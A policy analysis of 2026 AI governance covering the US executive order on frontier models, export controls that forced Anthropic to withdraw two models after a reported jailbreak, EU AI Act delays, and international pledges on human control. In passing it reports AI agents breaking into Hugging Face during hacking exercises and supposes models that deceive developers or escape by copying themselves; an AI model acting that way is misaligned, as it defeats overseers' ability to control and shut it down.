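The legislative framework followed in March 2026. Its recommendations bind nobody unless Congress acts on them. Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators* reported that the administration firmly opposed any new regulatory body for AI and preferred to rely on existing ones. By early June, members of both parties had drafted a bill that would temporarily pre-empt some state laws, and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according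 to the law firm Pillsbury. Illinois enacted its law on frontier models in July despite the threat of lawsuits.

States wrote most of the binding rules that American developers could read in advance, and those were the rules the administration tried hardest to remove.

### The order Trump postponed in May

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April made some officials want more control. Hassett suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted.

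They had largely won before the order was ready to sign. Tech Policy Press compared the May draft with the final text and found that both were voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to selected partners.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects" (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He also said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Sacks, by then no longer a White House adviser, had raised objections with Trump personally, including to the 90-day period.

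The Washington Times (2026) wrote that others attributed the opposition to Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as well, and that OpenAI had reportedly supported the order. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest the industry was split. Less than four months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, which fits poorly with his reported opposition to the order.

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The main known change was a cut from 90 days to 30. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called this "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

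### What the June order does

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of how well they can hack. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get it early.

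The 30 days run up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", not to its public release as many summaries say, so the government could see a model well before the public does. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reproduces the text with comments.

The order covers little of what worried Amodei. CNAS's researchers pointed out that it deals only with hacking, not biological risks, and applies only to models that a company plans to release. A company could use a more dangerous model in its own laboratory without telling anyone, so the order would probably not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, added that the order provided no new money and did not define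 "covered frontier model".

The best-known clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House repeated the point in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". But Just Security, a legal journal, published an argument that the clause gave up no power Trump had, because he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order did not invoke one.

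The clause also left the powers he did have untouched. Under the order's general provisions, nothing in it impairs the authority the law already gives a government department. The Commerce Department had authority over exports and used it ten days later.

### The action against Anthropic's models

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter to Anthropic that required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

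The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Officials have used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

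Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relies on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the military intelligence risk as his reason.

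The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around the filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. He said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Fox Business that the company's handling of the matter had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

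Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. It argued that officials would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if they applied the same standard to everyone.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. An independent assessment would answer part of Anthropic's complaint, but because the letter is private, outsiders cannot judge how good the assessment was.

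Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it declined to offer its models for "all lawful purposes", and the two were still fighting over this in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June letter. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

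Later events make the grudge a less complete explanation. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards before the withdrawal. An administration that mainly wanted to hurt the company could have kept the controls in place for longer than 18 days. The administration had also begun asking OpenAI, which it was not fighting in court, to hold back a model.

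### Whether using a model is an export

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This rule fits a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers send questions over the internet and get answers, without ever receiving the weights.

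The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. According to Mayer Brown, the export bureau had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

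The government can reasonably reply that access does give away some of the technology if a Chinese laboratory can train its own model on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this risk to one the government already accepts for ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the code a programmer wrote. Officials would need to explain why AI is different. They might say that distillation is cheaper and the stakes are higher, but this is a better argument for changing the rule than for reinterpreting it.

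One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide the question.

The administration had earlier discarded a more suitable tool. In January 2025, Biden's officials issued a public rule that put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled technologies. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it would have "saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. When officials wanted to restrict a model 13 months later, they had no published category for it, so they used a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to bar every foreigner, including Canadians, from the model.

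### Whether this amounts to a licensing system

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models. He set out his reasoning at length in August 2026 in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and made the argument again in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), which the legal site Lawfare published on 13 October. He accepts that no single step created the system. But he argues that the administration has come to decide what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when it can go on sale, as a licensing authority would.

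Conner's main evidence is how OpenAI behaved after the action against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the model the "green light". OpenAI had agreed to all of this, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's products off the market. Conner concludes that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests.

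This complaint also comes from outside the Democratic Party. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, had already called the June order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The administration denies this. Officials do not "provide approvals for AI releases", one of them told CNBC, and companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House science office had earlier posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it thought would chill free speech and innovation. Sacks said the order was meant only for models with much greater hacking ability than earlier ones, not for routine updates. On this view, the government responded to one emergency, lifted the controls once the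 company had fixed the problem, and made a request that another company could have refused.

The administration is right that the route in the June order is legally voluntary, since no statute requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. But Kessler, who runs export controls, told the House committee that companies which ignore the route now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. A company that hears this will probably not regard the route as optional.

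Most of Conner's evidence still comes from two companies in one summer. If a company released a covered model without first offering it to the government and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence against his argument.

The written framework might settle some of this, but the administration has not published it. Fortune (2026) reported that officials reviewed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others in early August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner's October article lists what outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The second point matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

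Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, mainly on grounds of national security and commercial confidentiality. An index of them, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. It also lists 28 emails and letters to AI companies that identify partners "cleared for pre-release access". Even if there was no formal approval of releases, someone in the government was evidently approving customers for early access.

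### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a timetable for applying its rules. In July 2025, when European companies were asking for a delay, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws.

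The delay applies to high-risk systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Developers and users of these systems were due to meet most of their duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission argued that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. It proposed to start the duties once they were, with a final deadline. The European Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates, which their negotiators agreed in May 2026:

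| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

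The Commission had a fair point about the standards, because a company cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But officials could have foreseen the problem in July, when the Commission was still ruling out a delay. Pressure from industry and fear of falling behind the United States probably explain some of the Commission's change of position.

The Omnibus kept the rules closest to von der Leyen's 2023 warning about extinction, which cover the dangers that leaders at Bletchley had emphasised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models still have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. But the Omnibus postponed many of the rules for everyday harms. That delay most hurts people whom ordinary software might treat unfairly, such as a job applicant whom a program rejects in 2027.

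### Britain's missing bill

Britain never got as far as passing a law. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for frontier developers. The King's Speech that followed, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not name a bill. In 2025 ministers talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which gave them more to argue about and a reason to take longer. Starmer resigned in June 2026 without having introduced it.

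Waiting had some advantages, since a British law could do little about models built in California and ministers could learn from other countries' mistakes. But the promise had been narrow from the start. A short bill could have given the AI Security Institute the right to test new models before their release in Britain, without settling what artists should be paid. When Burnham took over, the institute still needed companies' consent to run such tests.

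### What "no guardrails" rejects

The American government spoke against rules but made a company withdraw two frontier models. Britain's promised bill never forced a company to do so. In his post of 14 September, Trump defended both his government's opposition to rules and the forced withdrawal. His position is consistent if "no guardrails" means that there are no rules companies know in advance, but officials can still use their power case by case.

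| What a developer needs to know | EU duties for the most capable models | US practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is my model covered? | The Act presumes so above a published amount of training computation | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests |
| What must I do? | Duties in the Act, with a public code of practice | Follow an unpublished framework, described as voluntary |
| What if I refuse? | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No stated penalty, but officials may use export controls |
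| Who can overrule the decision? | The EU's courts | American courts, whose power to review export controls is limited |

Case-by-case power has advantages, above all speed. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed, a government that had to hold a public consultation first would have acted too late. A published threshold can also be a poor guide to danger, because companies may build more capable models with less computation. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

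Its main weakness is that it depends on the judgment and honesty of whoever holds it. Conner imagines a president who lets his own party have the best model before an election but refuses it to the other, or who blocks one company's model but approves one from a competitor in which his family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but because the criteria and the list of partners are secret, the public would struggle to find out if it did. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter from Congress asking the Commerce Department what guidance other developers could rely on.

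Discretionary power can also fail to protect anyone. A rule requires officials to act on a dangerous model even if they like the company or doubt the danger, while a president with discretion may do nothing. Trump says AI will not escape human control. A president who believes that may use his powers against hacking tools but ignore a model that deceives its own developers.

A lack of rules also doesn't guarantee speed. Sacks had fought to cut a voluntary review from 90 days to 30 so that it would not delay anyone, but Anthropic then lost its two best models for 18 days and OpenAI had to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" that created major uncertainty. An accelerationist might reasonably prefer a compulsory test with a fixed deadline, because a company could at least plan for it.

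A government can combine these approaches. Rules can give officials an emergency power and specify when it applies, how long it lasts and who can review it. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclose the decision and courts can review it. Anthropic asked for something similar. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

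The administration could move in this direction without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features of models that worry it and publish them in a temporary category of the export-control list. Companies would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence. Trump would also find it harder to say that he had added no guardrails.

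## Human control: the wording leaders came to share in late 2026

While the Trump administration kept its framework for testing AI models secret, other leaders published three texts about keeping control of AI. Finland and Norway launched their call on 21 September, as leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November, and Andy Burnham presented four guardrails to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Xi Jinping had asked for human control in July, and his government repeated the phrase after he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

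These leaders disagree about much of AI policy, so it is surprising that they share a principle. They may have moved closer together since the Paris summit of February 2025, or the principle may be loose enough for each of them to carry on as before.

### The call from Finland and Norway

On 16 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, was among those who had warned about AI before Støre spoke. Støre's comparison is a good argument for taking such warnings seriously, but it also shows why he needed help from abroad. Governments license arms factories and can close them, while Norway had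 no such power over a company in San Francisco.

Five days later, Støre and Alexander Stubb published their call with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, William Ruto of Kenya and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the count was 21 countries by the next day. The launch list on the Finnish president's website does not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. No signatory governed a country where a leading frontier developer has its headquarters.

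The leaders agreed that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". A company can have one of these without the others. In July, OpenAI's staff directed their models to work on a set of hacking exercises but did not stop the models before they broke into Hugging Face.

The signatories listed "mandatory pre-deployment testing" among the safety protocols that companies should develop, but they did not promise to pass a law requiring it. Without such a law, a company can remove a test from its own protocol, so the request is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. The signatories asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

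They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead only to a meeting, whereas a conditional pause would require work to stop. Even a meeting would be an improvement, because governments have no agreed point at which they must respond to a new capability. But the call does not specify any thresholds, so someone would first have to choose and measure them.

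The signatories mentioned pace only when they noted that scientists and executives were worried about it. Støre went further in the launch statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). He said that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a speed that lets people keep control of it, which comes close to a head of government arguing for pacing. But he did not say that development was already too fast, or how anyone would know. He may have left the idea out of the call to get more leaders to sign.

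The call had some influence on later meetings. On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, and Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, her ministry described the main message as developing AI in a "human-centric and well-governed manner" and sharing its benefits more evenly. This message is much vaguer than a request for independent evaluators with enough access to do their job.

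### What the Paris signatories promised

Six governments signed Macron's declaration on 9 November: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, and four civil society groups supported it, including LawZero, the safety organisation run by Yoshua Bengio, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list but leaves out one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, without explanation.

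Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September call are also missing from the Dutch list, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Ireland. Macron may not have asked all of them, so their absence doesn't mean they objected.

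The American government's absence mattered less than it might have, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris. Some of the most important companies were now making promises themselves, whereas in September governments had asked companies to act.

The signatories listed "loss of control" among the risks they wanted to reduce, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The declaration leaders signed in the same city 21 months earlier mentioned none of these risks. Britain refused to sign that earlier declaration partly because it did not address hard questions about national security, an objection that would be harder to make to the new text.

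The most useful promise is the developers' commitment to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model's operation, "including during training and internal use". This goes beyond the September call, which asked for tests before deployment, and covers the stages at which the June and July break-ins happened.

The declaration gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of such mechanisms. Here a pause means stopping a model that is already running, which is different from the pause Bernie Sanders wants. A company could keep its promise and still train new models as fast as it liked.

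Developers promised to shut down only operations "within their control". That is reasonable for companies such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish the weights of some of their models, because they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promised nothing specific about it. The wording causes a more serious problem if a model escapes by copying itself to machines that the company does not own. The promise would then no longer apply, just when people most needed a way to stop the model.

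The promise on outside testing has even more qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let evaluators in could argue that keeping them out is consistent with its existing practices.

The signatories also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, under their oversight. This commitment has practical effect in France or the Netherlands, where the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers, but it requires nothing in a country without standards. Two months after Trump told "Leakers" to beware, governments made a clearer promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who raise concerns on reasonable grounds.

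The French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to set their own limits, but a shared limit would protect careful companies from less careful competitors. Defenders of the declaration could answer that companies and governments need common tests before they can agree on a common limit. The signatories did promise to work on common tests and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, but they didn't set a date for agreeing on limits, which they could have done.

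The published versions of the declaration differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include it among the areas that need immediate results, but the version from Mark Carney's office omits the word. The word may be missing only because officials were still editing, but rivals find verification the hardest part of any agreement to accept.

### Burnham's guardrails and the institute's letter

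Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter that the directors of the AI Security Institute sent him on 29 November. The directors are named on the institute's website, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham's office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026), while he was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

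The directors thought AI might outgrow people's "ability to oversee and control" it if nothing changed, though they stressed their uncertainty. They also wrote that AI self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes both passages. Burnham went a little further, saying the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", but he added that it was not "all doom".

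The directors also wrote in the letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for "substantially more capable systems". This claim is less dramatic than a forecast but harder to dismiss, because it is about existing research, which the directors' job requires them to know, and a critic could refute it by producing the evidence.

Burnham wanted international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out as follows:

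- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Developers could start meeting the guardrails on openness and independent checks now. The one about AI doing what people want is a goal, and Burnham did not say what should happen if a developer cannot reach it. Read together with the letter, it has a consequence he did not mention. If nobody has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, no developer can show that such a system would meet this guardrail. A government that required developers to meet it would have to impose a conditional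 pause, stopping companies from building those systems until the evidence existed.

Burnham asked for much less. He wanted companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's optional help with independent evaluations. He might reply that a British ban would only have moved the work elsewhere, but that is a good reason to seek an international agreement. He might also say that researchers may find the evidence in time, but the letter contains little to support that hope.

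MPs from three parties had already offered Burnham a more demanding list. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's approach. They included the lack of independent verification and mandatory incident reporting, which Burnham's guardrails partly address. The report also found no legal powers to access models, no controls on training and internal use, and no power to stop a developer. Byrne, who chairs the committee and questioned Burnham on 30 November, wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of its principles, but Burnham did not announce those legal powers.

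Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it has a different purpose. It would make providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would also cover data centres. A recent attack had given him an immediate reason to care about this. It forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he thought AI tools had probably helped the attackers. Keeping AI under human control would not have prevented the attack if the attackers fully controlled their tools, so that danger belongs under the guardrail about bad actors.

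Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The leaders will not meet until that November, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait so long. Dario Amodei had written in September 2026 that a far more dangerous swarm of AI agents could exist within 6 to 12 months, so on his timetable the compact would come too late. Burnham's main answer is that the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He also set up and will chair a cabinet committee on AI, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

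The G20 suits Burnham's purpose because the United States and China are both members, but it works by consensus, so either could block the compact. China would probably reject the line in his own statement that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

### Comparing the clauses

| | UN call, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November | Burnham's guardrails, 30 November |
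|---|---|---|---|
| Who backed it | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch list | The British government |
| Who stayed out | US, China, Britain, France | US, China, Google, Meta | Burnham has yet to ask for signatures |
| Outside testing | "Mandatory" before deployment, under companies' own protocols | Where appropriate and proportionate | Independent experts can check developers |
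| Training and internal use | No specific request | Developers must be able to shut models down | No specific request |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Companies and governments share warnings, and explore a joint mechanism | Developers report quickly |
| International body | UN members explore a new one | Signatories build on existing networks | A compact among G20 members |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
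| Limit on pace | None | None | None |

Besides using the same phrase about control, leaders in all three texts wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models, and developers or governments to share information about serious incidents. The declaration from the February 2025 summit included neither proposal. A government drafting a law could start from these two points and expect other governments to understand it.

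The word "mandatory" disappeared between the September call and the Paris declaration in November. The companies that would have to undergo the tests signed only the declaration, so they may have asked for softer wording. Or Macron, who wanted "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", a phrase in the declaration, may have thought that compulsory tests belonged in a law. In either case, the governments that used the stronger language had little power over the leading developers, and the developers agreed to weaker terms.

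### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, the governments with the most power over frontier AI, were negotiating separately. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. Axios reported this under the headline *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

An incident channel between the two presidents could be useful even if their countries never agree on anything else. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company did not know whose they were. If agents from an American laboratory got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them, and a message from Washington might prevent retaliation. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took about three months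 to tell Australia's government about the June breach. The channel would work much better if developers had to report incidents promptly, which is one of Burnham's guardrails.

The term "super intelligence" makes it harder to tell what the dialogue is for. Elsewhere in this dispute it means the kind of system Sanders wants to ban. But Voice of America's report on the later Shenzhen talks, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, used "SI" for military systems, which suggests the term is a grander name for AI in general. A dialogue about present-day AI could begin with hacking and military targeting, while one about superintelligence would have to address systems that nobody knows how to control. If the Americans and the Chinese mean different things by the term, they could talk for months before noticing.

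In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI but said that he and Xi agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same words in Shanghai in July, so China's government did not have to change its position to repeat them. The sentence in China's account also includes no way to check whether either country complies.

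Bessent described a more specific agreement, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but without a text, neither side can hold the other to it. Joe Biden's White House did better in November 2024, when it recorded in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrow, but it clearly identified the decision it covered. The involvement Bessent described could mean as little as an officer approving a hundred targets an hour from a list drawn up by software.

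Trump's two positions in Shenzhen are easier to reconcile than they sound. An understanding with Xi would leave him free to decide what it required of American companies, whereas an international institution like the one Stubb wants would have standards that other governments helped write. He made a similar choice at home, where he rejected general rules but kept the power to act against a particular company. But his remark weakens one argument for speed. If he believes China will accept joint guardrails, he can no longer say that it would refuse every limit, although it might still refuse to slow down.

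### Borrowing Trump's word

Eleven days after Shenzhen, Burnham described "guardrails" as Trump's word and thought it could give leaders a common language. Trump did not invent the term, but crediting him was shrewd, because Burnham needs his agreement if the G20 is to adopt a compact. Trump has asked for joint guardrails with China, so he would find it awkward to dismiss a British proposal as the work of "negative forces".

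The risk is that Trump and Burnham agree only on the word "guardrails". In September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham wants independent experts to check what developers are doing. Trump could sign a compact in favour of guardrails and say that America already had one in its president, and Burnham would find it hard to argue that he had misunderstood the word.

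Whether borrowing the wording was worthwhile depends largely on the standards the institute publishes. If they specify, for example, what evaluators must be able to see and how soon a developer must report an incident, a leader who signs up to the compact will have agreed to something others can check. If the compact contains only the four guardrails as Burnham first described them, Trump might accept it because it would change so little.

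### Whether a supporter of full speed could sign

The founders of effective accelerationism were willing to see machines replace people, which is incompatible with permanent "human control". But hardly any politician agrees with them, so the principle excludes almost nobody in government.

A more ordinary supporter of speed could sincerely endorse the principle that people should control AI. Trump says that robots "will not be taking over", and David Sacks thought in August 2025 that people were still in control of AI. If they are right, developers already satisfy the principle and can continue as they are. Sanders could endorse the same principle because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, and then cite it as a reason for his ban. All three could agree that people should control advanced AI while still disagreeing about whether people will be able to.

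The Paris declaration's other clauses rule out more than its principle of human control does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration while competing to build better models, and it does not require any of them to delay one. The United States still refused to sign. Its government may have objected to the outside evaluation, to the oversight by national authorities, or simply to a text written by other countries. Trump would also have had to endorse the statement that loss of control is a risk, two months after calling such warnings a hoax.

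How much "control" would slow companies down depends on what people must be able to do. The weakest reading requires only that someone can switch a system off. That takes a developer little time, and most supporters of speed would want an off switch anyway. A stricter reading, closer to Burnham's first guardrail, also requires people to understand what a system is doing well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The strictest reading requires people to direct how AI develops, so AI could not build its successors without them.

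The stricter readings would slow AI development. Suppose AI agents could produce an improved model every week and a team of testers needed four weeks to examine one. If people had to understand each model before the agents used it to build the next, each new model would take five weeks instead of one. The company could hire more testers or use AI to help, but some tests take time however many people work on them, and an AI that helps check other AIs needs checking too. A leader who insisted on the strictest reading would therefore support a speed limit like the one in Amodei's November plan, even without using the word "pace".

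Burnham's principle that humans must "always retain control over AI systems" could support any of these readings. He described development with little or no human involvement as the tipping point to avoid, which suggests the strictest reading. But his requests to companies fit the weakest, and Trump or Xi could choose that one when they negotiate the compact.

None of the readings specifies which humans should be in control. A dictator whose AI did exactly what he wanted would satisfy the principle in its plainest form. When Xi asks for human control, he can mean control by the Communist Party, and an AI company can mean control by its own executives. Burnham wants elected governments to shape the technology. Støre and Stubb want AI to comply with international law, which at least rules out some uses of a perfectly obedient system.

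The phrase still has some value. If evaluators found that a developer could not reliably stop one of its own models, a government that had signed up to human control would have to act or explain why it had not. But evaluators can only find such a problem if they are able to examine the models.

### Four leaders who signed in September

Micheál Martin, the prime minister of Ireland, signed the September call and later urged AI's critics to see the positives. These positions are compatible. The call itself begins with AI's potential to improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, and someone can be enthusiastic about a medicine and still want a regulator to test it.

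But Martin had committed himself to so little that it is hard to think of a speech about AI that would have broken his promise. He had joined a request for companies to test their models and for governments to develop standards, and he could keep praising AI even if neither did so. His remarks are therefore weak evidence of whether he has changed his mind. A decision, such as opposing stronger powers for evaluators in the EU, would count against him. Ireland had unusual influence over such decisions in late 2026 because it was chairing meetings of EU ministers. It also had a reason to be careful, because Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris declaration, have their European headquarters in Dublin.

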